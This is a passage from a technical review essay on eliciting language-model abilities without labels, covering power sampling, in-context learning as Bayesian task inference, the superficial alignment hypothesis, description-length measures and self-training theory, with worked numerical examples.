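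Finetuning on the chosen responses kept some of the gain. Phi-3.5-Mini improved on greedy decoding by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K, all relative to its original accuracy. Mistral 7B improved by 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of more than 5 percentage points. These figures are probably on the high side, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task on which best-of-50 did well and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

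### The gap between generating and verifying

Log probability is a crude form of judgment, and models can also evaluate their responses when asked. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps base models. For each question they drew 128 responses and had the same model judge each one. The generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the responses that pass the model's check − accuracy of all its responses

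A positive gap means that the model's judgment contains information it could use to improve.

On GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, the smallest models, including Llama 2 7B, had almost no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models consistently had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Asking only for "Correct" or "Incorrect" was less reliable and sometimes made the selected responses worse.

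Song and colleagues also divided the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. For some methods of checking, this relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. That fits the finding that ICM matched golden labels on TruthfulQA only with the larger Llama model, although ICM doesn't use a model to check responses.

Most models had no useful gap on questions that require looking up a fact. This makes sense because checking a factual claim usually takes the same knowledge as stating it, while checking a calculation can be easier than doing it. The missing gap is a problem for the sharpening view of label-free elicitation, since TruthfulQA consists largely of factual claims.

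A majority vote can also act as the check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a positive gap of this kind on three test sets. With a majority vote, the model only needs to reach the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if it cannot recognise a correct solution.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of sharpening with no training at all. Their target is the power distribution,

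π₀(y | x)^β, rescaled to add up to one

which is the same distribution that reinforcement learning on log probability aims for, with β = 1 + 1/λ. They found β = 4 best.

Low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution because it raises the probability of each next token to a power separately, as simple bootstrapping does with each answer. In the sauces example at β = 4, the power distribution increases the probability of mayonnaise for both from 30% to 68%, while low-temperature sampling lowers it to 21% when the burger sauce is sampled first.

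Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling when only relative probabilities are available:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
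3. Accept the new version with probability min{1, [π₀(new)^β / π₀(old)^β] · [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]}. Here q is the probability that step 2 produces one version from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The ratio of q values corrects for step 2's existing bias towards likely text. On competition mathematics, the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

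Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For the GRPO results, the same models were trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
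|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
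| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the Qwen models, power sampling scored within four points of GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The Phi results are less informative, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

Low temperature alone accounts for much of power sampling's gain. On MATH500, power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B closes 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO, but only 61% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO. The warning about leaked benchmark data in Qwen models also applies to these results.

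Several researchers have since made the procedure faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an estimate of where each next token will lead, and reports cutting waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial responses in parallel and reports speeds 7 to 40 times higher, with scores at least as good as the original sampler's in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites from the points where the model is least certain, and reaches 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is one point above the original sampler's score, a difference within the sampling error of a 500-problem test.

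These gains may have little to do with the power distribution itself. In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss showed in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers don't reach it. When they ran the parallel method with 64 partial responses, the ones it kept had only six distinct beginnings. A higher β should also have produced likelier finished responses, but their probabilities hardly changed. A simpler method that periodically keeps and copies the likeliest partial responses reproduced most of the gains.

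Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly towards the power distribution, which brought them much closer to it. This training gave higher accuracy than low-temperature sampling only where the model already suited the task reasonably well, and the gains were noisy. These results don't contradict the simpler finding by Huang and colleagues that picking likely responses often helps. But if likelihood reliably indicated correctness, a closer approximation should have helped more consistently.

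### The likeliest response and the likeliest answer

One reason for the inconsistency is that different responses can end in the same answer. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer with probability 0.15 each, and one leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.25. The remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of other responses. The correct answer leads by 45% to 25%, but the most likely response is wrong. After sharpening with β = 4, the wrong answer leads by 72% to 28%.

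Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They took majority votes over several responses, with and without power sampling, for three models on three benchmarks. Power sampling lowered the accuracy of the vote in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. In the case they examined most closely, power sampling raised the average probability of a correct response but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer by more.

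They also point out that a single β affects questions very differently. At β = 4, a response that is twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely, and one that is 100 times as likely becomes 100 million times as likely. The same setting can therefore change one question's distribution slightly and reduce another's to a single response. The choice of self-reward matters for the same reason, which may explain why majority voting generally did better than log probability in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

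### One yes-or-no label at a time

ICM's tasks have two possible labels, and the model gives its label without writing out any reasoning. It can therefore compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly, without any search, and the more likely label is already its zero-shot answer. Sharpening makes the model more confident in that answer but never changes it.

If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6, for example, sharpening at β = 4 raises it to 0.84. If "True" is correct, a randomly sampled label is then more likely to be right. But sharpening doesn't change the zero-shot accuracy that Wen and colleagues report, because they count the more likely label as the model's answer. A model sharpened on one TruthfulQA claim at a time would still score about 60%, while ICM reached 90.9%. Finetuning on the zero-shot answers might produce a model that is more accurate than those answers,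 but only if it learned a pattern from many items that corrected some of its mistakes, which is a different explanation from sharpening.

The improvement on ProntoQA does not contradict this. Its answers are true or false, but the models wrote out their reasoning first, so there were many possible responses to search through.

Sharpening can also make the correct answer less likely. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, the correct answer to each question had a probability of 0.46 and the popular mistake 0.54. At β = 4, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.34.

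### Sharpening all the answers together

The result is different if a "response" is the list of answers to all the questions. The log probability of that list is its coherence, so the most likely response is the most coherent policy. Gibbs sampling then converges to the power distribution with the same β. On this reading, the sharpening and compression views describe the same target.

In the writers example with ten questions, the fully correct list has a probability of 0.40, which makes it the most likely list. If we sample six whole lists, there is a 95% chance that at least one is fully correct, and best-of-six would then select it.

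Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised finetuning is close to this joint version of sharpening because it rewards whole batches of answers. ICM also considers the labels together, but scores them by mutual predictability instead of coherence.

The two views still explain different things. Sharpening explains that zero-shot prompting misses the most coherent set of answers because a model can easily score a complete set but cannot easily find the best one. Sharpening doesn't explain why that set should be correct, whereas compression offers a reason to expect this, based on patterns in human text.

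The theorems on coverage do not carry over to large datasets. If a model gives each of 2,560 correct labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones, the complete set has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁷, and best-of-N sampling would need more than 10¹¹⁷ samples to find it. ICM and Gibbs sampling avoid this problem by revising one label at a time, but the best-of-N guarantees do not cover this kind of search.

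## Third view: labels only tell the model which task is meant

According to the third view, golden labels in these experiments mostly show the model which of its existing skills to use, rather than teaching it new ones. Pretraining has already taught the model to judge arithmetic, truthfulness and tone, and a few thousand labels add little to those skills. Wen and colleagues built ICM on this premise.

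If this view is right, further golden labels add little once a model has identified the task. A method that identifies the task in some other way should then perform nearly as well as supervised finetuning, so matching supervised finetuning is a more modest achievement than it sounds.

### Inferring the task from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea. It models every document as having a hidden concept that governs how its text unfolds. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict text well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists names with nationalities, it infers the concept the examples share and uses it to predict the nationality that follows the next name.

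With "task" in place of "concept", and slightly simplified, the prediction for a new input x is

p(y | x, prompt) = Σ p(y | x, task) · p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) · p(prompt | task)

The first factor is how common the task was in pretraining, and the second is how well it predicts the examples in the prompt.

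Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews labelled Yes or No, and the model assigns probabilities to three possible tasks. Yes could mean that the review is positive, is about the food, or mentions a price. The person who wrote the prompt meant the food task. The prior probabilities below are invented, and under each task, any label has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Review | Label | Positive | About the food | Mentions a price |
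|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any examples | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| "The soup was delicious." | Yes | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| "The fish was cold." | Yes | 18% | 82% | 0.3% |
| "The waiters were charming." | No | 2% | 97% | 0.4% |

The soup review doesn't distinguish the two leading tasks, because both predict a Yes, but the next two reviews do distinguish them. For a new review, "The dessert was burnt", the probability of the intended answer rises from 34% with no examples to 88% with three, without the model learning anything about food.

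Choosing among three tasks takes at most 1.6 bits of information, and choosing among a million equally likely tasks takes 20. The labels of 2,560 true-or-false items can carry up to 2,560 bits, more than 100 times what either choice requires.

Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for text from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states with fixed probabilities. After n examples, the evidence for a wrong task relative to the intended one is exp(n · r), where r is the average log ratio of their likelihoods per example. In the table, r is −1.46 for "positive" against "about the food", and ten examples at that rate would cut the odds of the wrong task by a factor of more than two million.

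The proof needs r to be negative for every wrong task, which isn't guaranteed. Prompts differ from ordinary text, since biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the evidence in each example has to outweigh the error these jumps cause. The proof also assumes that the intended task is among the concepts in the pretraining text. If tasks are hard to tell apart, the guarantee weakens, but the model's error still falls as the examples get longer, because the inputs also provide evidence about the task.

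*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Tests of real models have given mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of biased coin flips. The models often started with a poor prior but then updated it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examined the explicit probabilities models gave to competing hypotheses. These generally broke Bayes' rule unless the model could reason at length or run code.

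Explicit beliefs may differ from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues describe, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The order of examples is a more direct problem, as it is for the compression view. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work that found models weight examples differently depending on their position in the prompt. Bayesian inference is therefore best treated as an approximation here too.

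### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Early evidence suggested that the labels in a prompt hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced correct labels with random ones in prompts that usually had 16 examples. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

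Other features of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and what kind of answer to expect.

A further test gave two of the models prompts in which every label was wrong. Three of the four combinations of model and task type kept at least 92% of the improvement over zero-shot prompting. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification.

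This supports the idea that models recognise familiar tasks, but it fits poorly with the rapid updating in the restaurant example. When a task has only two labels, a prompt with every label wrong consistently follows the reverse of the intended rule. If each label favoured the reversed rule by 9 to 1, as in the example, 16 labels would favour it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Models that still gave the usual answers must have treated the labels as very weak evidence, or started with an extremely strong prior against the reversed rule.

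The models' low accuracy may also explain part of the result. Several models were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and the set of labels, and ignores which label goes with which input. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and learning by removing all description of the task and replacing the label words with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 for positive and 1 for negative.

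They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from three families. Even models with 350 million parameters scored above chance with random labels, but this accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary symbols improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with ordinary labels. The gap between correct and random labels also widened as models grew, so the 2022 finding holds mainly for small models and short prompts.

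This experiment measures learning only in a weak sense, because a model that learns that 0 stands for positive could already recognize a positive review. Pan and colleagues accept that the ability to learn such codes might be an advanced form of recognition. The improvement with model size was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A model that only recognised tasks would make the same prediction for an item whatever labels the other items had. A good set of labels would then score no higher on mutual predictability than a shuffled one, so the score could not guide ICM's search. ICM therefore depends on the sensitivity to labels that Pan and colleagues found in larger models. Along with the larger model's greater knowledge, this may help explain why ICM did better with the larger Llama model on TruthfulQA.

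Experiments from 2025 with reversed labels gave conflicting results on how far this sensitivity goes. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models shown reversed sentiment labels followed them in 51.6% of predictions on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. With two possible labels, accuracy therefore fell to roughly chance. The examples disrupted the usual task without teaching the reversed one. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate is zero by definition, because no prediction can match both the correct label and its opposite.

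*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite for questions about a passage in the prompt. All the models tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned a consistently altered set of labels. Models may learn reversed labels more easily when the answer depends on the passage than when the reversal contradicts a strong association, such as "wonderful" with "positive".

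### How much finetuning changes

The corresponding claim about finetuning is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and learns during finetuning which format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this by comparing chat models with their base models token by token. They had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The models' first choices matched at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the large differences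 were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts usually appeared where the models agreed.

They then gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and as few as three carefully styled examples. In their tests, the prompted models matched or beat the finetuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

However, high average agreement can hide important differences. The base model continues text that the chat model has already started, so an early word that finetuning changed can affect everything after it. In a true-or-false task the whole answer is a single token, so a small share of changed tokens could include every answer. Although chat training changes few words overall, finetuning could still add a lot to accuracy on a particular task.

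*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found less support for the hypothesis. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. These changes were enough to make responses safer and less toxic, but left a gap on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that a model can already contain knowledge that changing its last layer can't bring out. They found other ways to adapt a model that needed less added information and gave higher accuracy.

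### Measuring the information that finetuning supplies

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague word "superficial" with a length in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights. The model itself doesn't count towards the length. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length.

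On GSM8K, where the model has to solve the problems itself, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on this. A 7-billion-parameter model never got above 1.1% when randomly initialised, but reached 67.6% after pretraining.

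Most of the ability therefore came from pretraining, but the last few points can require a large program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its highest score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, though a shorter program may well exist. Full post-training raised its best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any adaptation of the pretrained version had reached. Post-training may have taught the model some of this additional ability, since the data included GSM8K's training set.

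Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the training run itself to separate eliciting a skill from teaching one. Two of them, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike, also worked on ICM. Imagine that Alice sends Bob the labels of a dataset, and that both have the inputs and the same starting model. Alice encodes each label using the model's current prediction, so a predictable label takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that label before she sends the next. At the end, they have identical trained models. Excess description length is

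EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits that Alice needs for label i, n is the number of labels, and L is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs on new items.

Here are three invented cases with 1,000 true-or-false labels. In each, the untrained model needs one bit per label.

| Case | Bits per label during training | Bits sent | n · L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
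| Elicitation | 1 for the first 20 labels, then 0.3 | 314 | 300 | 14 |
| Teaching | Falls steadily from 1 to 0.3 | 650 | 300 | 350 |
| Random labels | Stays at 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Elicitation and teaching begin and end at the same level of performance, so comparing the model before and after training could not distinguish them. EDL can, but it depends on the training settings as well as the model. With a very low learning rate, a model might learn even a familiar task slowly and appear to be learning something new.

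Donoway and colleagues work mostly with theory and toy models. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of the model's best performance.

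*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

These measurements are the best evidence for the third view, but they show how much information a model needs, not how easy that information is to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the finished program and leave out the search that produced it. A task may need only a short adjustment to the model, but finding that adjustment could still require a large set of correct labels.

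### Where the predictions hold

If labels mostly identify the task, label-free methods should match golden labels when there are few of them, but fall behind once there are enough to teach the model more than which task is meant. ICM's main results fit the first prediction, since the golden sets had at most 2,560 labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues' results fit the second. They found that golden finetuning gained about 10 points from much larger training sets, while the label-free baselines they tested gained less. Claude 4 Sonnet reward models trained on 5,000 human labels also outperformed those trained with ICM, which is consistent with the second prediction.

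Label-free methods should also fail when nothing shows the model which task is meant. ICM's failure on the poem task fits this prediction. The model presumably had the necessary skill, because spotting the word "sun" is easy, and a few labels would have shown it what the researchers wanted.

The view also helps explain the uneven results of joint inference. Training without labels nearly matched supervised finetuning on judging whether a review is positive and on sorting news by topic, which are common tasks with familiar labels. TREC's question categories follow one dataset's conventions, which a model would have to learn from labels. But counting objects in photographs is easy to recognise as a task, so the 43-point gap there suggests that the model learned something from the labels beyond which task was meant.

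This interpretation was made after the results were known, and it could easily be stretched to fit any result. Whenever label-free training succeeds, one can say the model only needed to recognise the task, and whenever it fails, that the model needed to be taught. EDL could provide an independent check. The view predicts that golden labels will have a low EDL on tasks where label-free methods match them, and a high EDL on tasks such as counting, where the model recognises the task but still falls short.

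### Choosing a task without correct labels

In the restaurant example, correct labels moved the model towards the intended task. A label-free method doesn't have those labels, and its own mistakes can point the model towards the wrong task. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, the model initially gives the correct answer to each question a probability of 0.46. One golden label makes a careful writer much more likely and raises the probability of the correct answer to the next question to 0.88. If the model instead treats its own best guess, the popular mistake, as a label, a careless writer becomes more likely and that probability falls to 0.10.

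The third view explains why a small amount of information is enough, but not where a label-free method gets it. Some of that information may come from the prompt. ICM prompts the model to judge whether a claim is true or whether one response is "more helpful and harmless" than another, and this wording already favours the intended task. The wording can't be enough on its own, because zero-shot prompts used similar wording and did much worse.

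The format of the examples may also help. Wen and colleagues cite Min and colleagues to explain why ICM starts from a few random labels. But in tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, random labels in the prompt did about as well as correct ones only on Alpaca. They fell short on GSM8K verification, so the content of the labels mattered there too. Something must then lead the search to correct labels, whether it is the salience of the intended concept, the coherence of correct answers or the tendency of scattered errors to cancel out.

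## Fourth view: errors in self-made labels cancel out

A model trained on imperfect labels (the student) can be more accurate than the labels. Researchers have studied this effect since the 1990s. They explain that correct labels follow a pattern while mistakes are scattered, so a student that learns the pattern avoids many of the mistakes.

### Voting

Voting is the simplest case. Suppose five people independently answer a true-or-false question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

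10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If each of the five people has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than one person alone. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority does no better than any one of them.

Real errors are usually partly independent and partly shared. Suppose all voters make the same mistake on 20% of the questions, and on the rest each voter is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 80%.

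In label-free training, each item usually has just one self-made label, so it isn't possible to take a majority vote on a single item. But a student that treats similar items alike pools their labels. If it has to give the same answer to five similar claims, the majority label fits the training labels best.

### Two views of the same input

In 1998, Blum and Mitchell developed a rigorous version of this idea called co-training, which uses two separate sets of features, or views, of each input. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the links pointing to it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that the original method assumes either view alone is enough to predict the label, and that the two views are independent once the label is known.

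Suppose a classifier that sees only the links sorts pages into sport and other topics, and mislabels a share α of each class. A student that sees only the words learns from these labels and has a true error rate of e. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = α(1 − e) + e(1 − α) = α + e(1 − 2α)

With α = 0.3, a perfect student disagrees with the labels on 30% of pages, while a student with a 10% error rate disagrees on 34%. So the student that best fits the faulty labels makes no mistakes. At α = 0.5, every student disagrees with the labels on half of the pages, so the labels are useless. Above 0.5, the student that best fits the labels is always wrong.

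Language models that label their own training data don't satisfy the independence assumption. The labeller and the student read the same text and start from the same weights, so they are likely to share mistakes. Balcan, Blum and Yang later replaced independence with a weaker condition called expansion, but their analysis still required every confident label to be correct.

### How correct labels spread to similar inputs

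Wei and colleagues extended the expansion condition to labels that contain mistakes. They call two inputs neighbours if small permitted changes to each can produce the same input. For photographs, the changes might be cropping and slight alterations to the pixels. A class has expansion factor c if every small enough set V of its members satisfies

P(neighbours of V) ≥ c · P(V)

where P is the share of the class, and the neighbours of V include V itself. If c is 6, any set of mislabelled images that makes up 3% of a class has neighbours that make up at least 18%.

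The theory also assumes that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Let μ be the share of inputs whose correct label can change under the permitted alterations. Wei and colleagues train a student to fit the pseudo-labels and to give the same answer before and after such alterations. They prove that the best student under this objective has

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

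With c = 6 and μ = 0, pseudo-labels that are 10% wrong produce a student that is at most 4% wrong. The theorem requires c to be above 3, because at 3 the bound on the student's error is no lower than the pseudo-labels' error. It also requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class be wrong.

The proof is easiest to follow for a student that always gives neighbours the same answer. Suppose it copies the wrong labels on 3% of the items. It must also give wrong answers to their neighbours in the same class, which make up at least 18% of the items. At most 10% of the items have wrong labels, so at least 8% have correct labels that the student contradicts. Copying the mistakes improves the fit on 3% of the items and worsens it on at least 8%, so a student that gave the correct answers would fit the labels better.

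The two figures are equal at 2%, so the best student keeps mistakes on at most 2% of the items. By a similar argument, it introduces new mistakes on at most another 2%, which gives the total of 4%.

A companion theorem uses no labels. The student only has to give neighbours consistent answers and use every class often enough. The second requirement rules out constant answers, much as ICM's consistency rule does. If c is above 1 for sets of up to half a class, and classes are well enough separated, the student's groups match the true classes with an error of at most the larger of 2μ and cμ/(c − 1). But the data don't show which group has which name, so the labels may come out reversed, as they may in contrast-consistent search.

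Wei and colleagues could not check expansion directly on real photographs, because even 100,000 training images are too far apart to be neighbours. They used an image generator instead, which let them search all the images it could produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours that were much closer than anything in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This supports the expansion assumption for generated images but does not establish the value of c for real data.

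### A strong student with a weak teacher

The same idea may explain how GPT-4 learned from the labels of a much weaker model and became more accurate than its teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model gives the same input the same wrong label every time, rather than making random mistakes, so a sufficiently flexible student could copy all its labels, including the wrong ones. The student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the mistakes without also getting other inputs wrong.

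Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly and nothing more. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. This classifier cannot easily treat a review differently because of one word.

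The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs, and the bounds come from the theory.

| Reviews | Rule's error | Student's error | Upper bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Negative, not labelled | – | 16% | 37% |
| Positive, not labelled | – | 29% | 33% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did not reduce the overall number of mistakes on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. The theory predicted the improvement on negative reviews, but its upper bound of 37% for positive reviews was compatible with either an improvement or a decline.

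To estimate expansion, Lang and colleagues used language models to rewrite mislabelled reviews as similar reviews that the rule labels correctly. They then took the correctly labelled reviews that a student gets right and measured how well these connect to the mislabelled ones. The expansion factor was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. These factors can't be compared with Wei and colleagues' c, because they relate shares of two different groups, correctly labelled and mislabelled reviews.

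Calculating the exact factor requires finding the set of reviews that expands least, which is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues trained students on many samples and used the lowest value they found. The true value could be lower, so the bounds in the table are estimates.

Lang and colleagues also make a weaker assumption about the student than earlier work did. Wei and colleagues count an input as consistent only if the student's answer stays the same under every permitted alteration. Lang and colleagues assume only that the student gives most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, which is more realistic for ordinary training.

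### A limit on what unlabelled data can do

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs relate to the correct labels. Such assumptions matter because unlabelled data reduce the number of labels a learner needs by at most a constant factor in the worst case, according to Qiu and colleagues' summary of a 2008 result by Ben-David, Lu and Pál.

For example, suppose a learner has to work out the pass mark of an exam from 100 randomly chosen scores, each labeled pass or fail. If the learner guesses that the pass mark is just above the highest failing score, it will misclassify about 1% of students on average. If it also has everyone else's scores, without knowing who passed, it can instead choose the median of all the scores between the highest known fail and the lowest known pass. This halves the average error to about 0.5%, as doubling the number of labeled scores would.

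If the pass mark could be anywhere, a learner with no marked scores can't infer anything about it from the other scores. But if the learner knows that few students score near the pass mark, a gap in the scores shows roughly where it is. Separation between classes plays the same role in Wei and colleagues' theory.

Qiu and colleagues add that the constant factor depends on the number of dimensions in the data and can be large. In one statistical problem they cite, unlabelled data make efficient learning possible, while methods using only labelled data would take an impractical amount of computation. They suggest that coherence makes the best use of this advantage in language models, but their theorems don't measure it.

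The limit does not rule out label-free elicitation, because a base model brings knowledge from pretraining as well as the unlabelled questions.

### Consistency as a projection

Mohri and colleagues call a model coherent if it answers equivalent inputs, such as two wordings of a question, in the same way. Replacing a model with the closest coherent one is a projection, like finding the point on a flat surface closest to a point above it.

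Their main guarantee resembles Pythagoras's theorem:

d(ideal, new) ≤ d(ideal, original) − d(new, original)

Here d is a measure of difference averaged over the inputs. It can be any Bregman divergence, such as squared distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The guarantee assumes that the ideal model is coherent and is one of the models the procedure can choose.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in another, and both wordings are equally common. The closest coherent model, measured by squared distance, gives it 0.6 in both. The average squared distance between the correct answer's probability and 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.16. This reduction of 0.04 equals the average squared distance between the original and new models' probabilities, so a researcher could calculate it without knowing which answer is correct.

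However, a model can move closer to the ideal and still become less accurate. If the original model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in the two wordings, the new model gives it 0.4 in both. The average squared distance again falls by 0.04, from 0.40 to 0.36, but the original model's top answer was correct in one wording and the new model's is wrong in both. Like voting, averaging favours whichever answer was stronger to begin with.

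The theory also covers an ideal model that is slightly incoherent, for example because a paraphrase subtly changes the meaning. Improvement is still certain if the incoherence is small enough compared with the change the projection makes. This condition can be very strict. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and no probability below 1%, the incoherence must be less than about 1/40,000 of the change.

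#### Why the minimax version fails

The projection depends on the choice of divergence. One way to avoid choosing is the minimax version, which selects the coherent model whose largest divergence from the original, across a family of divergences, is as small as possible. Mohri and colleagues show that this version can produce a model further from the ideal than the original was.

In the counterexample, two equivalent inputs have three possible answers. The original model puts all its probability on answer 1 for the first input and on answer 2 for the second. The minimax solution gives each of these two answers a probability of one half for both inputs. If the ideal model always gives answer 2, the original model was exactly right on the second input, and the minimax solution is worse there. If the divergence puts enough weight on this error, the minimax solution is further from the ideal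 overall. With a weight of 13, for example, the divergence doubles from 1 to 2.

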